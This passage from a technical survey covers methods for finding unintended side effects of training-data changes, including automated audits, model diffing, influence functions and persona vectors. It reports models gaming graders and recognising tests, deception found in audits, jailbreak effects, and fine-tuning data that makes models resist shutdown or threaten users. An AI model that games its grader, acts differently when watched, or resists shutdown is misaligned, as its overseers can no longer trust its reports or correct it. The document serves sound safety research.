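Even a precise measurement covers only behaviours that someone thought to measure. OpenAI didn't count its models' mentions of goblins until a researcher happened to notice a few. To look for other changes, a developer can have another model probe the new version in open-ended conversations, compare the two versions' answers or internal activations, or train the new version to describe how it has changed. These methods still depend on choices made in advance, such as which scenarios or prompts to use, and can miss changes that those choices leave out.

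### Automated behavioural audits

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, investigates another. The auditor reads a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore, and then simulates the tested model's users and environment. According to Anthropic, it can send messages as a user, set the system prompt, invent tools and make up their results, write the beginning of the tested model's answer, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts on a list of traits. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that a first trial on 14 models revealed deception and whistleblowing, among other behaviours. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

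For the audit in the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic ran 2,600 sessions on each model it compared. The sessions were based on about 1,300 scenarios, most of them written by hand, and a judge scored the results on several dozen traits. Some sessions gave the model real tools on an isolated computer, copies of Anthropic's internal code or the start of a real work session. Anthropic used two auditor models, one of them a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful, because it expected that version to be good at provoking misuse. The auditors generally agreed, and switching from one to the other never reversed a significant difference between two models. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which of the two auditors is used, but it doesn't show what share of real changes the audit finds.

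An audit can easily miss a change that appears in only one kind of situation. With 2,600 sessions and 1,300 scenarios, each scenario gets about two sessions. If a new fault appears half the time in one scenario, there is a 25% chance that neither session shows it. Even if both do and the judge's score for each jumps from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale, the average over all the sessions rises by only 0.006. A developer looking for unexpected changes should therefore read the transcripts with extreme scores as well as compare averages.

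Comparing two versions of a model is also harder with an auditor than with fixed prompts. The auditor adapts to each answer, so the two versions soon end up in different conversations, and the developer loses much of the benefit of comparing their answers to the same prompts.

The list of traits also limits what a judge can find. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release reported that it sometimes told users to go to bed. A judge with a list of alignment traits might well ignore this. Anthropic also acknowledges that it would ideally have better measurements of whether the model games its training.

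Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. If a data change makes a model better at recognising tests, its audit scores could improve without changing how it treats real users. Opus 4.8 very consistently rated transcripts of real internal use as more realistic than test transcripts, except for one narrow group of tests that used isolated computers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make the scenarios more realistic and added 70 new scenarios.

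#### Reviewing behaviour during training

Reinforcement learning produces far more transcripts than any audit, and a developer can search them for surprising behaviour. Anthropic calls this a training data review, although it covers the model's behaviour during training rather than the examples in a dataset. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts throughout training.

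Most notably, in about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. At that rate, 300,000 transcripts contain about 300 cases, enough to reveal a pattern, while 2,600 audit sessions would contain about three.

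Anthropic says such speculation was more common than in earlier models, but describes the comparison as anecdotal. Measuring the change would require reviewing each model's training with the same summariser and mix of tasks. The review also covers only what the model does in its training tasks. A summariser may leave out a small detail, such as an odd word, that doesn't seem important in any single transcript.

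### Comparing answers in pairs

An audit scores each version separately. Another approach is to give both versions the same prompts, then have a language model compare the answers and describe any differences. Language models can nearly always suggest some difference between two sets of texts, so the suggestions need testing on answers the model hasn't seen.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into groups by subject. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the changed one, then writes a short description of how they differ. A cheaper model then gets that description and one new answer at a time, without being told which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.

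Pope and colleagues measure each description's success by its AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher score than a random answer from the changed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They keep the descriptions whose AUC is significantly above 0.5 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

To check whether the method finds known changes, the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants power. They tested each persona four times, using groups of prompts about the other 35. At least one group revealed the persona in every test, and on average 65% of the groups did. The rate ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, which the model was probably reluctant to express. Nearly all the groups produced a description that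 passed the statistical test, so about a third of the descriptions captured a real difference but didn't identify the persona behind it. Prompting a persona also changes a model's behaviour much more than most data edits do.

The researchers then compared models before and after three real changes. One Llama model had been trained on a large set of reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had edited another model's weights directly to change ten facts. The third was a public Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

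| Change | Prompts about personality and opinions (135 groups) | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning examples | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model with ten edited facts often began to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and to describe entertainers as political figures. One edit had taught it that Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change in the model's personality or opinions. The model made to forget Harry Potter left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong slightly more often, but prompts about personality did not reveal this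 at all.

#### How many of the reported differences are false?

The 5% in the correction is a target for the share of discoveries that are false, not an error rate that Pope and colleagues measured. They point to the zero in the table as evidence that the method doesn't produce false differences. If the two models behaved identically on those prompts, the correction should produce no false discoveries in about 95% of runs, so three runs with no discoveries are reassuring but weak evidence. Running the method many times on two sets of answers from the same model, as Kaplan did with behaviour scores, would measure the error rate directly.

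A description can also pass the test without every part of it being true. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one statement, and the statement can pass even if only one of them helps to tell the models apart. A developer still has to test each part separately. As with any comparison between two single training runs, a real difference may also come from the random seed rather than the change in data.

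#### Rare habits and hidden assumptions

The method is badly suited to rare changes. If a new habit appears in 1% of answers, GPT-5 has only an 18% chance of seeing it in a group of 20 answers. Across 135 groups it would see about 27 cases, but rarely two in the same group, so it would be unlikely to mention the habit. Statistical testing wouldn't help much. If the habit appears in 1% of one model's answers and none of the other's, even a perfect judge would get an AUC of only 0.505, while the weakest differences that passed in the case studies had AUCs of about 0.57.

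In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads more answers before proposing anything. It lists the differences between the two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, then the researchers group similar differences and summarise each group. A judge tests each summarised difference on 500 new prompts. The difference's frequency is the share of prompts where it applies to either model, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts where it points to the right model.

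They tried this on a Qwen model fine-tuned only on risky financial advice. The proposal that it gave unethical or dangerous advice had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts) and an accuracy of 100%. A difference this rare would be easy to miss in a sample of 20 answers. Using the same method, they also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

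Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found changes that Google hadn't documented. The newer preview put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. They confirmed these figures without a judge by searching the text for tables and equations. Both versions are real commercial models, but outsiders can't tell whether a change in training data caused the differences.

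The method failed on a Gemma model that some of the same researchers had earlier fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. It found side effects (shorter answers, factual errors and occasional broken output) but not the assumption itself. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out that assumption, and the model never stated it, so reading the answers could not reveal it.

These methods are cheap enough to run on every version. Pope and colleagues paid about 9 cents to have models write and test each description, or around $18 for all 200 groups of prompts, not counting the cost of generating the answers. Kempf and colleagues warn that such methods are not reliable enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

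### Comparing the models' internals

A developer who has the weights of both versions of a model can look for changes that don't yet show in its answers. One option is to compare the probabilities the two versions give to each possible next token, which can shift even when the chosen word stays the same. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this on text unrelated to the fine-tuning and ranks tokens by how often their probabilities are among those that change most. But when Kempf and colleagues tried a similar comparison, they mostly found differences in formatting.

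#### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the comparison goes a step further inside. They run a model from before fine-tuning and one from after it on 10,000 pieces of random web text and record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens. They then subtract one model's activations from the other's and average over the texts:

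$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{new}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{old}}(x_i)\right].$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$. To interpret the average difference, they insert it into another prompt and see which words the model predicts. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests.

One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The predicted words for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

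The method was tested on 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose such as believing false facts, giving bad advice or hiding a secret word. GPT-5 had to work out what each had been trained on. With the activation results and five questions to each pair of models, it identified the broad purpose 91% of the time. With 50 questions but no activation results, it did so 39% of the time. It got most of the details right for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the activation results.

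The researchers themselves raise a serious objection to using this method on ordinary dataset versions. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by keeping that subject active all the time, which is a kind of overfitting. When they removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary web text, two of the three models did better, and the result for the third was unclear.

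Mixing in other data removes most of the trace. Adding just 4,000 unrelated web texts to 40,000 training documents about false facts weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the lowest grade for identifying the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. If a developer retrains on a mixture where 300 new examples are outnumbered more than 3,000 to one, this method will probably find nothing, even if the examples have side effects.

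The method may work better when the developer continues training on the new examples alone. The researchers compared models that had not yet had chat training with models that had gone through chat training and then narrow fine-tuning. GPT-5 still identified the narrow subject about as well, although the comparison also included all the changes from chat training.

A developer usually knows the subject of the new examples already, so a finding like "this model learned about baking" adds little. The method is more useful when the data has a hidden influence, as with the number sequences, or when someone outside the company has the model but not its data. Finding a side effect would still require testing the model's behaviour.

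Other methods compare many features separately instead of measuring one average difference. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary of features for both models, so researchers can look for features that belong to only one of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends this to models with different architectures, which matters because new releases often change the architecture too. Stage-wise model diffing (Transformer Circuits Thread) tracks how features change through several fine-tuning runs, to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the changed model. It requires the same model at two points in training and the data used for each. A developer who continues training an existing model would have both, but the reported experiments used models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, not routine updates.

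#### How much fine-tuning affects a single answer

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to one prompt. In each layer, they give the fine-tuned model's current activations to both the original layer and the fine-tuned layer. The original layer's output is the pretraining part, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part. They add up each part over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, and call the totals $P$ and $F$:

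$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\|F\|}{\|P\|+\|F\|}.$$

If $P$ has length 3 and $F$ has length 1, the score is 0.25. Because $F$ is a sum of vectors, contributions from different layers can cancel out if they point in opposite directions.

On seven open models, three kinds of attack that get around safety training all lowered the score. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the score also predicted which attacks would succeed, with an AUC of 0.87. These results make sense if refusals come mostly from fine-tuning and the attacks weaken its influence.

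The score measures how much fine-tuning contributed, not what it changed, so it can't identify a side effect. A developer could perhaps use the old version in place of the pretrained model, score a large set of prompts, and read the answers to those where the new training contributed most. But Nuti and colleagues designed the score to compare a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, and two similar versions might differ too little to rank prompts reliably.

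### Training a model to report its own changes

It would be simpler if a developer could ask the new model what had changed. Earlier researchers trained models to report behaviours they had deliberately taught them. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tried to extend this to changes that may have been unintended.

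The researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B that other people had published for their own purposes. An LLM judge scored each version's answers to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. The researchers compared these scores with the original model's to label each version as safer, riskier or largely unchanged in each category.

They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of these versions. It learned to answer questions such as how the model's safety had shifted on the topic of dangerous weapons. Their own design processes the original model's output and the effect of fine-tuning separately, which a standard adapter doesn't do. They trained the adapters on about 80% of the models and nine of the categories, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

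The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models not used in training. The possible answers are safer, unchanged and riskier. The probe is a classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
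| Always giving the most common training label | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Asking without an adapter does no better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The new adapter does much better than that, but the more relevant baseline is always giving the same answer. On new models and new categories, the test closest to finding an unexpected side effect, the adapter beats that baseline by 7.9 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. The test set had only about 21 models across both families, so the difference for Gemma could easily be chance.

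Accuracy makes the constant answer "unchanged" look better than it is, because that answer would never find a problem. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving the three labels equal weight. On new models and categories, the adapter's macro-F1 was substantially higher than the constant answer's for Qwen (43.5 compared with 21.7), but only slightly higher for Gemma (26.3 compared with 22.5).

When the models had been used in training but the categories were new, the probe did slightly better than the adapter on average. But an adapter can also write a report of what changed, which a probe can't. In all six combinations of model family and test setting, an LLM judge rated these reports more complete and accurate than those written without an adapter.

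The questions still name a safety category, so someone has to think of the category first. They would not prompt a model to report that it had started to mention goblins. The new adapter also works only with models whose fine-tuning is stored in separate added weights, as with LoRA. A developer checking one new version would get a more reliable answer by running the 1,523 requests directly. The adapter might be more useful to a website that hosts thousands of fine-tuned models and needs to decide which ones to test first.

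## Tracing a change to its examples and predicting it before training

Once a developer has found a side effect, the next step is to find the examples that caused it, which researchers call data attribution. The most direct method is ablation, which means training the model again without the suspected part of the data. Ablation needs no theory of how models learn, but testing each guess about the cause takes at least one more training run.

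### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Suppose a dataset version combines 20 component datasets. Training once on everything and then once without each component takes 21 runs. Using five seeds per run to account for seed variation raises the total to 105. Trying every combination of components would take $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, runs even with a single seed.

Leaving out one component at a time can also miss the cause completely. For example, if components A and B were each enough to teach the model to flatter users, the model would still flatter them when only one was left out.

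| Training data | Answers that flatter the user |
|---|---|
| All 20 components | 30% |
| All except A | 30% |
| All except B | 30% |
| All except A and B | 2% |

Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still there, so the developer would conclude that neither matters and look elsewhere.

The opposite error occurs when the model flatters users only after training on both components. Removing either one then lowers the rate by 28 points, so the two effects add up to 56 points, twice the actual increase. OpenAI suspected that several changes to GPT-4o had combined in this way to make it sycophantic.

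Removing half of the suspected components at a time is quicker when only one of them causes the behaviour, since five rounds are enough to find it among 20. If the behaviour survives the removal of each half in turn, at least two components can cause it, unless the starting model already had the behaviour.

Ablating a single example is harder, because tiny differences between runs can hide its effect. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes how to do it in pretraining, using two runs that differ in only one row of one batch. The paper reports that the weights were identical up to that point, even on different machines. Changing that row moved the final weights 44.1% as far apart as changing the seed did. But the barrier between the two models (usually defined as the rise in loss along a straight line between their weights) was only 3.0% of the barrier between models trained with different seeds.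 How far an example moves the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters.

### Datamodels

A datamodel gets more information from the same number of runs. The developer trains many models, each on a random selection of the components, and measures the behaviour in each. A regression then predicts the behaviour from the selection. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe this as fitting a "metamodel" to the results of retraining. In its simplest form, the prediction for a selection $S$ is

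$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{20}\beta_i\,\mathbf{1}[i\in S],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i\in S]$ is 1 if component $i$ is in the selection and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of including component $i$.

If each component is in a random half of the runs, its coefficient is roughly the mean score of the models trained with it minus the mean score of those trained without it, so every run helps to estimate every coefficient. With $m$ runs and a seed standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.4 points for 105 runs and a standard deviation of 2 points. Leaving out one component at a time with the same number of runs gives a standard error of 1.3 points, because each comparison uses only ten runs.

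The datamodel also identifies both components responsible for the flattery in the earlier example. Adding A raises the rate by 28 points when B is absent and by nothing when B is present, so A gets a coefficient of 14, and so does B. However, the regression adds these effects together even though they aren't additive, so it predicts 37% flattery with both components and 9% with neither, when the true figures are 30% and 2%. A term for A and B together would fix this, but 20 components have 190 possible pairs, and a regression with all of them needs at least 211 runs.

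Another problem is that each model trains on only about half of the usual data, so every component makes up about twice its normal share. A small component might have a side effect in these models that the full mixture would suppress.

### Influence functions

A regression over a million separate examples would take far too many training runs. Influence functions need no retraining. They estimate how the model would change if one example counted slightly more in training.

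Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average training loss, and let $\phi$ be a number that measures the behaviour. If example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of $\phi$ gives the change in behaviour per unit of extra weight:

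$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi)=-\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so it changes the behaviour by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

The curvature matters because the loss on the other examples rises faster for some weight changes than for others. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss curves steeply along the first ($H_{11}=100$) and gently along the second ($H_{22}=1$), with no interaction. If the example's gradient is $(-1,-1)$ and the behaviour's gradient is $(1,1)$, the influence is $0.01+1=1.01$. Nearly all of it comes through the second weight, because changing the first would raise the loss on the rest of the data much more. Ignoring the curvature and measuring only gradient overlap would give 2, with half from each weight.

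#### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to store. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. A cruder approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix.

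*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* combines several shortcuts. The researchers, at the non-profit EleutherAI, computed gradients only for the LoRA weights and compressed them with random projections. They also needed a measure of misalignment that has a gradient, which an LLM judge's score doesn't. So they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had a judge score them, and weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average for that question. Subtracting the average removes whatever good and bad answers share, such as being in English.

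Other errors remain even with an exact Hessian. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes through the data. It also estimates the effect of changing one example with all the others in place, so it has the same problem with redundancy as leaving out one component at a time.

### Does removing the flagged examples remove the behaviour?

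The way to check an influence score is to remove the examples it flags and retrain the model. The EleutherAI team did this with OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned only on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They chose which 20% of the examples to remove in several ways, and trained 12 models for each, with different seeds and data orders.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
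| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by a safety classifier | no significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by the same classifier | about 47% |

The scores contain information that the WildGuard classifier lacks, but removing the worst fifth of the data eliminated only about a ninth of the misalignment.

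The likely reason is redundancy, since all of the remaining 4,720 examples were bad advice too. The team found that a random 5% of the dataset, or 295 examples, produced as much misalignment as the whole. When they chose the 5% by influence, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% for the lowest-scoring examples to 60% for the highest. The ranking was therefore good at finding the strongest examples, but removing them left plenty of weaker ones that could still cause misalignment.

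Removal works better when the dataset also contains benign examples. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, including insecure code and mathematical mistakes, in which half of the examples were benign. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced "evil" or sycophantic behaviour in every setting. Their own method, which scores examples by their influence on an internal direction associated with a trait instead of on particular answers, worked best.

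They designed it that way because ordinary influence functions often pick out examples that share words with the test question but don't show the behaviour of interest. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple keyword search matched or beat influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

Separating a mixture of good and bad examples is also easier, and may not require influence functions. When the EleutherAI team mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Filtering by EK-FAC still changed the misalignment rate at least as much, so the labels "good" and "bad" evidently don't capture everything that affects it. But none of these experiments used data that looks harmless to a reader, such as the outdated bird names, where attribution would be most useful.

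Influence scores also worked best on the model used to compute them. Scores from another model still helped somewhat, so a developer who switches base models could use the old scores for a rough first look, but should recompute them before deleting any training data.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three influence methods in pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data to check whether the examples the methods flagged had properties relevant to a grammatical pattern or a fact. On average they did, but some lacked the target property itself, and how many were relevant depended on the setting. Flagged examples are therefore only candidates, which the developer still has to confirm by retraining.

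### Persona vectors

Influence functions as described here require a model that has already trained on the data. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, let researchers predict changes in behaviour before training.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The target model answers the same questions under both. The persona vector at a chosen layer is the difference between the mean activations:

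$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{no trait}}.$$

To forecast the effect of a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the developer has the untrained model write its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt. The projection difference is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pd}}(x,y)=v^\top\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right].$$

A positive value means the training answer lies further along the trait direction than the model's own answer. The average over a dataset predicts which way training will move the model.

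Subtracting the model's own answer matters because a model learns little from text it would already write. Suppose the training answers in a dataset have an average projection of 3.1 on the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers average 0.4, the difference is 2.7 and we should expect a shift towards sycophancy. If they average 3.0, the difference is only 0.1 and we should expect little shift.

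The projection difference is a simplified influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive it from an example's influence on the activation along $v$. They replace the Hessian with the identity, ignore how the gradients of the training and test prompts relate, and use the difference in activations as a stand-in for the gradient of the loss. Each simplification loses information but saves time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with an influence function, 142 seconds with the projection difference, and 57 seconds with the projection difference without the model's own answers. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 13 days, 39 hours and 16 hours.

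To forecast a shift in percentage points, a developer first has to calibrate the method by fine-tuning on several datasets and comparing the observed shifts with the projections. A small edit also barely changes the average over a large mixture. If 300 examples in a million have a projection difference of 2.7 and the rest have none, the average is 0.0008. Scoring the new examples separately makes more sense, but that score doesn't include how much the rest of the mixture will counteract them.

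The vector may not need recomputing for every version of the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and that a vector from an early checkpoint still steers the finished model after post-training. This result concerns steering, so a separate test would be needed to show whether an old vector also forecasts accurately. Any vector, old or new, covers only the trait that someone described.

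### From the trained domain to other domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule relating how strongly a model learns a behaviour in the trained domain to how strongly it shows that behaviour elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using only one narrow dataset at a time. Some datasets contained unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, so the models learned the behaviour to very different degrees.

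They found that the two rates usually lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation. This converts a rate into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution of the bell curve, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

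With invented values of $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, the line gives 31% unsafe answers in the other domain when 50% of the model's answers in the trained domain are unsafe, and 61% when 90% are.

Each pair of domains has its own line, which is mostly the same across model families. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, a single line accounted for 97% of the variance across models and settings. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay, which penalises large weights, hardly affected the slope. These settings can reduce the side effect, but mainly by making the model learn less from the data.

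The stricter test is to predict results for a model that wasn't used to fit the line. For sycophancy, the median $R^2$ was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the new model's average. For unsafe advice, the median was 0.67, and $R^2$ was below zero in 7 of 50 cases. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. Predictions with that much error are tolerable when the side effect appears in half of all answers, but useless for telling whether a small edit will raise a rate from 1% to 2%.

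#### Where the relation breaks

OLMo-3-7B didn't always follow the common line. After training on unsafe sports advice, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. Predictions for its cooking advice had an $R^2$ of −6.81, which is worse than always guessing the average, though the typical error was 14 points. $R^2$ was so low because the model's rate of unsafe cooking advice barely changed between runs, which left almost no variation to explain.

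Restricting training to a few layers also changes the slope of the line. Updating only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for do-it-yourself advice, while updating only the last three gave 0.37. Training only the last layers may therefore limit side effects without giving up the target behaviour, but the benefit was usually small. Updating the last layers led to less unsafe advice on other topics in 63% of comparisons between models that had learned the trained behaviour about equally well, with a median reduction of about 2 points. The reductions tended to be larger when the model had learned the behaviour strongly. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

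A line fitted with one judge can't be used with another. Of 547,156 answers, the main judge marked 25.4% as unsafe, while a judge using Betley and colleagues' stricter rubric marked 4.3%. The relation was still close to linear with the stricter rubric.

The method needs the behaviour's rate in the trained domain, which the developer can measure only after training, so it is not quite a forecast from data. Before training, the developer could estimate the worst case by assuming that the model will learn the behaviour almost completely, but this works only if the examples display the behaviour. The bird-name examples contain no claims to live in the 19th century, so there is no rate in the trained domain to start from.

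### Guessing the side effect by reading the data

To study how data can change a behaviour it doesn't display, researchers need many cases, and until recently they knew of only a few dozen. Ye and colleagues, at the research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used an automated search to build their collection of 6,575 datasets. Each has about 150 ordinary-looking examples and makes one of eight behaviours more common in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drink-driving and acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions about topics such as cooking and arithmetic. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could drive home.

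Most of the effects carry over from that small model to others. When the researchers fine-tuned five other Llama and Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. Among datasets whose effect three language models had all failed to identify, the figure was 53%.

But many effects are weak, and some don't survive retraining. One dataset makes the model threaten users, but only 3 of the model's 96 answers showed any sign of a threat. The researchers later released an extended collection with a stricter threshold, because fine-tuning on ordinary data also increased some of the behaviours. A dataset now has to increase a behaviour to three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on random samples of Tülu 3's data. When they retrained on 540 datasets from the new collection, 66% met the threshold again.

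#### Researchers against a language model

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets, chosen to range from easy to hard. The participants saw ten examples from a dataset, could open the rest, and picked one of the eight behaviours. Four failed an attention check, leaving 21 people and 168 predictions.

Each of the 64 datasets raised at least one behaviour besides the one it was selected for, so Ye and colleagues changed the scoring to count a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour that the dataset raised. They also report the results under the original scoring.

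| | Any behaviour the dataset raises | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Favouring a common answer raises a participant's score in the first column. About 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, so a participant who chose "resisting shutdown" every time would have beaten the average researcher. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer in 64 of the 82 trials where it failed to name the intended behaviour, and 44 of those 64 answers counted as correct. The second column is better evidence of skill, since that strategy would score only 12.5% there. GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better in that column than the researchers, who did only slightly better than chance.

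Both had an easier problem than a developer does, because they knew that each dataset had a side effect and that it was on a list of eight. A developer doesn't know whether there is a side effect and can't list all the possible ones. But the collection was designed to include surprising cases, so people might do better on typical data. The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each prediction.

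Ye and colleagues also ran a version without the list, in which Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and named up to four side effects it expected. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the collection, partly matched it for 37%, and matched it weakly or not at all for the rest. In the sample of 540 datasets, 19% of the time a guess matched a behaviour that the dataset raised, and 7% of the time it matched one that the dataset didn't raise. The guesses are therefore informative, but a developer who followed them would mostly test for things that hadn't changed.

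Even so, guesses take much less compute than training runs, so a developer could use them to decide which behaviours to test first. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model forecasts emergent misalignment by rating a dataset on factors thought to drive it, such as how common and how strong the corrupting examples are. A classifier then uses the forecast to decide which rows to drop before training.

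Whether to delete data based on a forecast depends on the false-alarm rate, which the multiple-choice test can't measure because "no side effect" wasn't an option. Suppose 50 of 1,000 component datasets have a serious side effect, and a forecaster catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 40 harmful datasets and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of the deletions would be mistakes. To measure the real rate, researchers could add harmless datasets to the test, perhaps starting with the random samples of Tülu 3's data, and let the forecaster answer "none".

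## Why dataset versions are hard to manage and regression-test

Nobody can reliably predict side effects from the data, so a developer has to record each dataset version and test the model trained on it. Existing tools mostly solve the record-keeping and can show exactly which examples differ between two versions, but they can't show how those differences will affect the model.

### Recording a version

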